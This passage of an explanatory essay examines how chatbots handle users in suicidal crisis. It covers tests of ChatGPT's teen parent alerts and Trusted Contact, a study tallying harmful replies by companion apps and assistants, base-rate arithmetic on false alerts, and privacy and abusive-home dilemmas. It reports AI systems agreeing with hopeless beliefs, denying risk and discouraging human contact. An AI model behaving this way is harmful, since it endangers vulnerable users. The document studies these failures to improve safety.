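Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes the most detailed outside test of these alerts. Its testers created more than a dozen accounts for invented teenagers and linked each to a parent. They then wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, but no parent received an alert.

OpenAI later explained that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can start. In Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), a company representative said the delay allows for identity checks, so that a teenager isn't linked to the wrong adult. Once the accounts are linked, OpenAI has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour. The delay explains only some of the missing alerts, because some test accounts had been linked for longer.

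The testers did get alerts from two accounts they used for weeks. Before OpenAI launched its teen version in August 2026, they sent 990 prompts from one account, and psychiatrists had judged that 541 of these called for a crisis resource. Two alerts arrived, one three hours and the other three days after the first of those 541. After the launch, they sent 450 prompts from another account, of which 251 called for a crisis resource. Two alerts arrived again, both within an hour.

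One timely alert about suicide might be enough for a parent to act, and 250 more would be unbearable, so two alerts from 251 prompts shouldn't be read as a detection rate below 1%. The lack of alerts on the new accounts is more worrying, because a teenager may disclose a crisis only once. Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of a message. The results fit that explanation, but they would also fit if OpenAI's reviewers saw some of the scripted conversations and didn't believe them. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how many conversations its software flags and how many its reviewers then dismiss.

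Adults can have trouble finding the feature in the first place. When NPR looked into Trusted Contact for *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), its reporter had never received a notice about it, and a colleague who opened a new account didn't see one either. ChatGPT's voice mode, where the feature doesn't yet work, at first suggested that the reporter was thinking of another app. OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave no figures. The company said ChatGPT may suggest setting up a contact when a user is already in distress, but the user then still has to choose someone, send an invitation and wait for an answer.

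### Do assistants refer people to help?

Common Sense Media also ran the same mental health prompts before and after the launch of the teen version. On the 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource, the share of replies naming a crisis line fell from 33% to 23%. It fell from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, and from 63% to 3% for depression. The share of replies that encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The underlying model may have changed between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not have caused these changes. ChatGPT also gave crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which called for them.

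Differences between assistants are larger. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) had a language model play six invented people in 960 conversations, each 20 turns long, with companion apps and general assistants. In each conversation, the user either had suicidal thoughts or was explicitly planning suicide. Another model, GPT-5.4, counted harmful behaviours in the replies, such as agreeing with hopeless beliefs, denying the risk or discouraging human contact.

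| | Harmful behaviours per conversation | Conversations with five or more |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI and Replika | 12.0–17.4 | 58–95% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0 | 65–100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | 10–23% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.4 | 10–23% |

The percentages are ranges across apps, character settings and stages of crisis. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 share one range. Gemini 3.1 Pro came between the two groups, with 28–43% of its conversations reaching five.

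Even the two safest assistants produced at least one harmful behaviour in nearly half of their conversations. An OpenAI model did the scoring, which could have favoured GPT-5.5, although Claude scored slightly better. Six experts checked the behaviour definitions and agreed with most of them. The invented users were Singaporean, and some mixed languages or used local slang, so the results may not carry over exactly to other countries. But the gap between the groups is too large for small scoring errors to explain. The gap also matters for handoffs, because the apps people choose for company were among the worst at protecting users who were planning suicide.

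### Getting someone to use the number

Naming a crisis line helps only if the person contacts it. In 2019, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock published a randomised trial of a way to make that more likely. They studied users of Koko, a mental health app, after software had flagged their posts as signs of a crisis. Only about a fifth said they were very likely to use the crisis services the app suggested. Some just wanted to chat, and others felt their thoughts were too intense.

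Some users also received a short automated exchange designed to address these obstacles. When the researchers followed up several hours later, this group reported using crisis services 23% more than the control group. However, only about 41% of participants answered the follow-up, and the researchers relied on self-reports. The trial measured whether people sought help, not whether they were safer afterwards.

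The extra exchange costs an operator almost nothing and requires no message to anyone else. An assistant would also be better suited to it than a banner, because an assistant can ask what is putting the user off. ChatGPT seems to have moved in the other direction for teenagers. In Common Sense Media's tests, the share of its crisis replies ending with a question fell from 28% to 2%.

Clinicians go further with what they call a warm handoff, in which one helper personally connects the patient to the next. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety in which this worked significantly better than an electronic referral. In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (Frances, 2025), the psychologist Ursula Whiteside proposes a similar handoff for chatbots. The assistant would connect the user to 988 and suggest ways to lower their distress during the call. Whiteside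 also wants chatbot companies to help pay for crisis services so that enough people are available to take these handoffs, which would otherwise lead to longer waits.

A warm handoff to a crisis line has a practical advantage over Trusted Contact at night, because 988 is staffed at 3 a.m., while a text to a user's sister may go unread until morning. OpenAI warns that contacts may not be available right away and that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service.

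### Why most alerts could be wrong

Finding people in danger is hard partly because they are a small share of users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If that rate still held for the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI reported in September 2026, it would amount to 1.8 million people a week.

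The table shows the weekly results for a hypothetical detector that catches 90% of users in crisis and wrongly flags either 0.1% or 1% of everyone else. It assumes that a person spends ten minutes reviewing each alert.

| | 0.1% wrongly flagged | 1% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 1.62 million | 1.62 million |
| False alerts | 1.2 million | 12 million |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 57% | 12% |
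| People in danger whom it misses | 180,000 | 180,000 |
| Full-time reviewers | 11,700 | 56,700 |

If a detector is right about 99% of users who are not in danger, seven out of eight of its alerts will still be false, because there are more than 600 such users for each one in danger. OpenAI makes the same point by comparing its detector to a test for a rare disease, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alerts but miss more people who need help.

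This problem may also affect the 0.15% figure. OpenAI calls it an initial estimate and warns that small differences in measurement can change it significantly. If its method wrongly counted even 0.1% of users, about two-thirds of the people in the estimate would have been included by mistake.

Review within an hour also requires staff on duty all night. Even with the lower error rate, about 2,800 people on average would need to be reading conversations at any moment. OpenAI describes its Trusted Contact reviewers as a small team. A team of 100 could read 24,000 conversations a week, about one for every 75 users in apparent danger. OpenAI can manage with so few reviewers only because most users have no linked parent or trusted contact, or because its software passes on only the most alarming cases.

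Even a correct alert doesn't mean that the user is about to die. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who said that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. A friend's visit could help the others too. But an operator can't justify a drastic step, such as sending the police, by assuming that each correct alert would save a life.

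The acceptable error rate therefore depends on what follows the alert. Being right 12% of the time may be good enough if ChatGPT asks a direct question or offers a crisis line's number, provided these messages aren't so frequent that people stop reading them. But that rate means about seven false alerts for every correct one, which would be far too many if each alert sent a message to the user's mother.

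### Privacy and the willingness to confide

An alert reveals something that the user may have told nobody else. OpenAI limits what it discloses by leaving the conversation out of the alert, but its reviewers have still read it. Saltz and Leibowicz note that chatbots lack protections equivalent to US medical privacy law, and that users often can't tell how long a company will keep what they disclose. Under Adam's Law, an operator that has alerted a parent to a crisis must keep the conversations that show the risk for at least three years and can't delete the child's account during that time. Those records could be vital evidence for a family like the Raines, but a 15-year-old who recovers may want them deleted.

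Keeping alerts vague also withholds useful information from parents. The alerts that Common Sense Media received didn't give the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't tell whether the danger had arisen ten minutes or several hours earlier. OpenAI could add the time without revealing anything the teenager wrote.

The prospect of an alert may also stop people from confiding in an assistant. Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but didn't tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). She died by suicide before Trusted Contact existed. An alert might have given her family a chance to help. But she may have confided in ChatGPT because she expected it to tell no one, in which case she might not have confided in a system that could alert her family. Whiteside says many people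 hide such thoughts because they fear judgement or losing control over their choices.

Suppose 1,000 users would mention suicidal thoughts if they trusted an assistant to keep them private, and a detector would catch 900. If fear of an alert keeps 200 of the 1,000 silent, the detector, at the same rate, catches only 720 of the remaining 800. The 200 also lose any help a careful reply would have given them. Alerts could still be worthwhile if they help the 720 enough, but nobody has measured either effect.

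Asking adults to choose a contact in advance reduces this problem, because those who dislike the idea can decline. In focus groups held by Whiteside's organisation, people who had experienced suicidal thoughts liked being able to name someone while they were thinking clearly. But the people who decline may be the most isolated. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman told NPR that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, and she doubts that a chatbot can overcome that belief.

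### When home is the danger

Teenagers have less choice about who receives an alert. One of Common Sense Media's invented users was Amara, a 14-year-old living with an abusive father. One message in the tests warned that the user's father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. The testers counted the lack of an alert as a failure, but for a real girl in Amara's position it might have been the safest result. Offering her a direct connection to a crisis line would be better than doing nothing or messaging her father.

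OpenAI's reviewers could learn of the abuse if the teenager mentioned it in the part of the conversation they read, but she might have mentioned it weeks earlier in another chat, or not at all. The company lets each teenager link to only one parent or guardian at a time, and Trusted Contact is for adults. OpenAI could let teenagers name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, to receive alerts when alerting a parent would be dangerous. The parent shouldn't be able to see or change that choice.

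### Acting on what the operator knows

These drawbacks don't excuse an operator that knows a user is in danger and does nothing. In the pharmacy cases, a pharmacist who knew a customer was in danger could usually meet the duty to warn by speaking to her or her doctor, both of whom were already involved in her treatment. An operator can always speak to the user. It should do so even on fairly weak evidence, since the user already knows what she has written and so loses no privacy when the assistant asks whether she is safe.

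Alerting another person requires better evidence and, for adults, consent given in advance. A user gives that consent when she names her brother as a contact. If she then stops calling him on bad nights because she expects OpenAI to alert him, and OpenAI carelessly fails to, she could be worse off and might have a claim for breach of an assumed duty. OpenAI would answer that it told her not to rely on the feature alone, which narrows what it promised. It would find it harder to explain why it never sent an alert that its own reviewers had approved.
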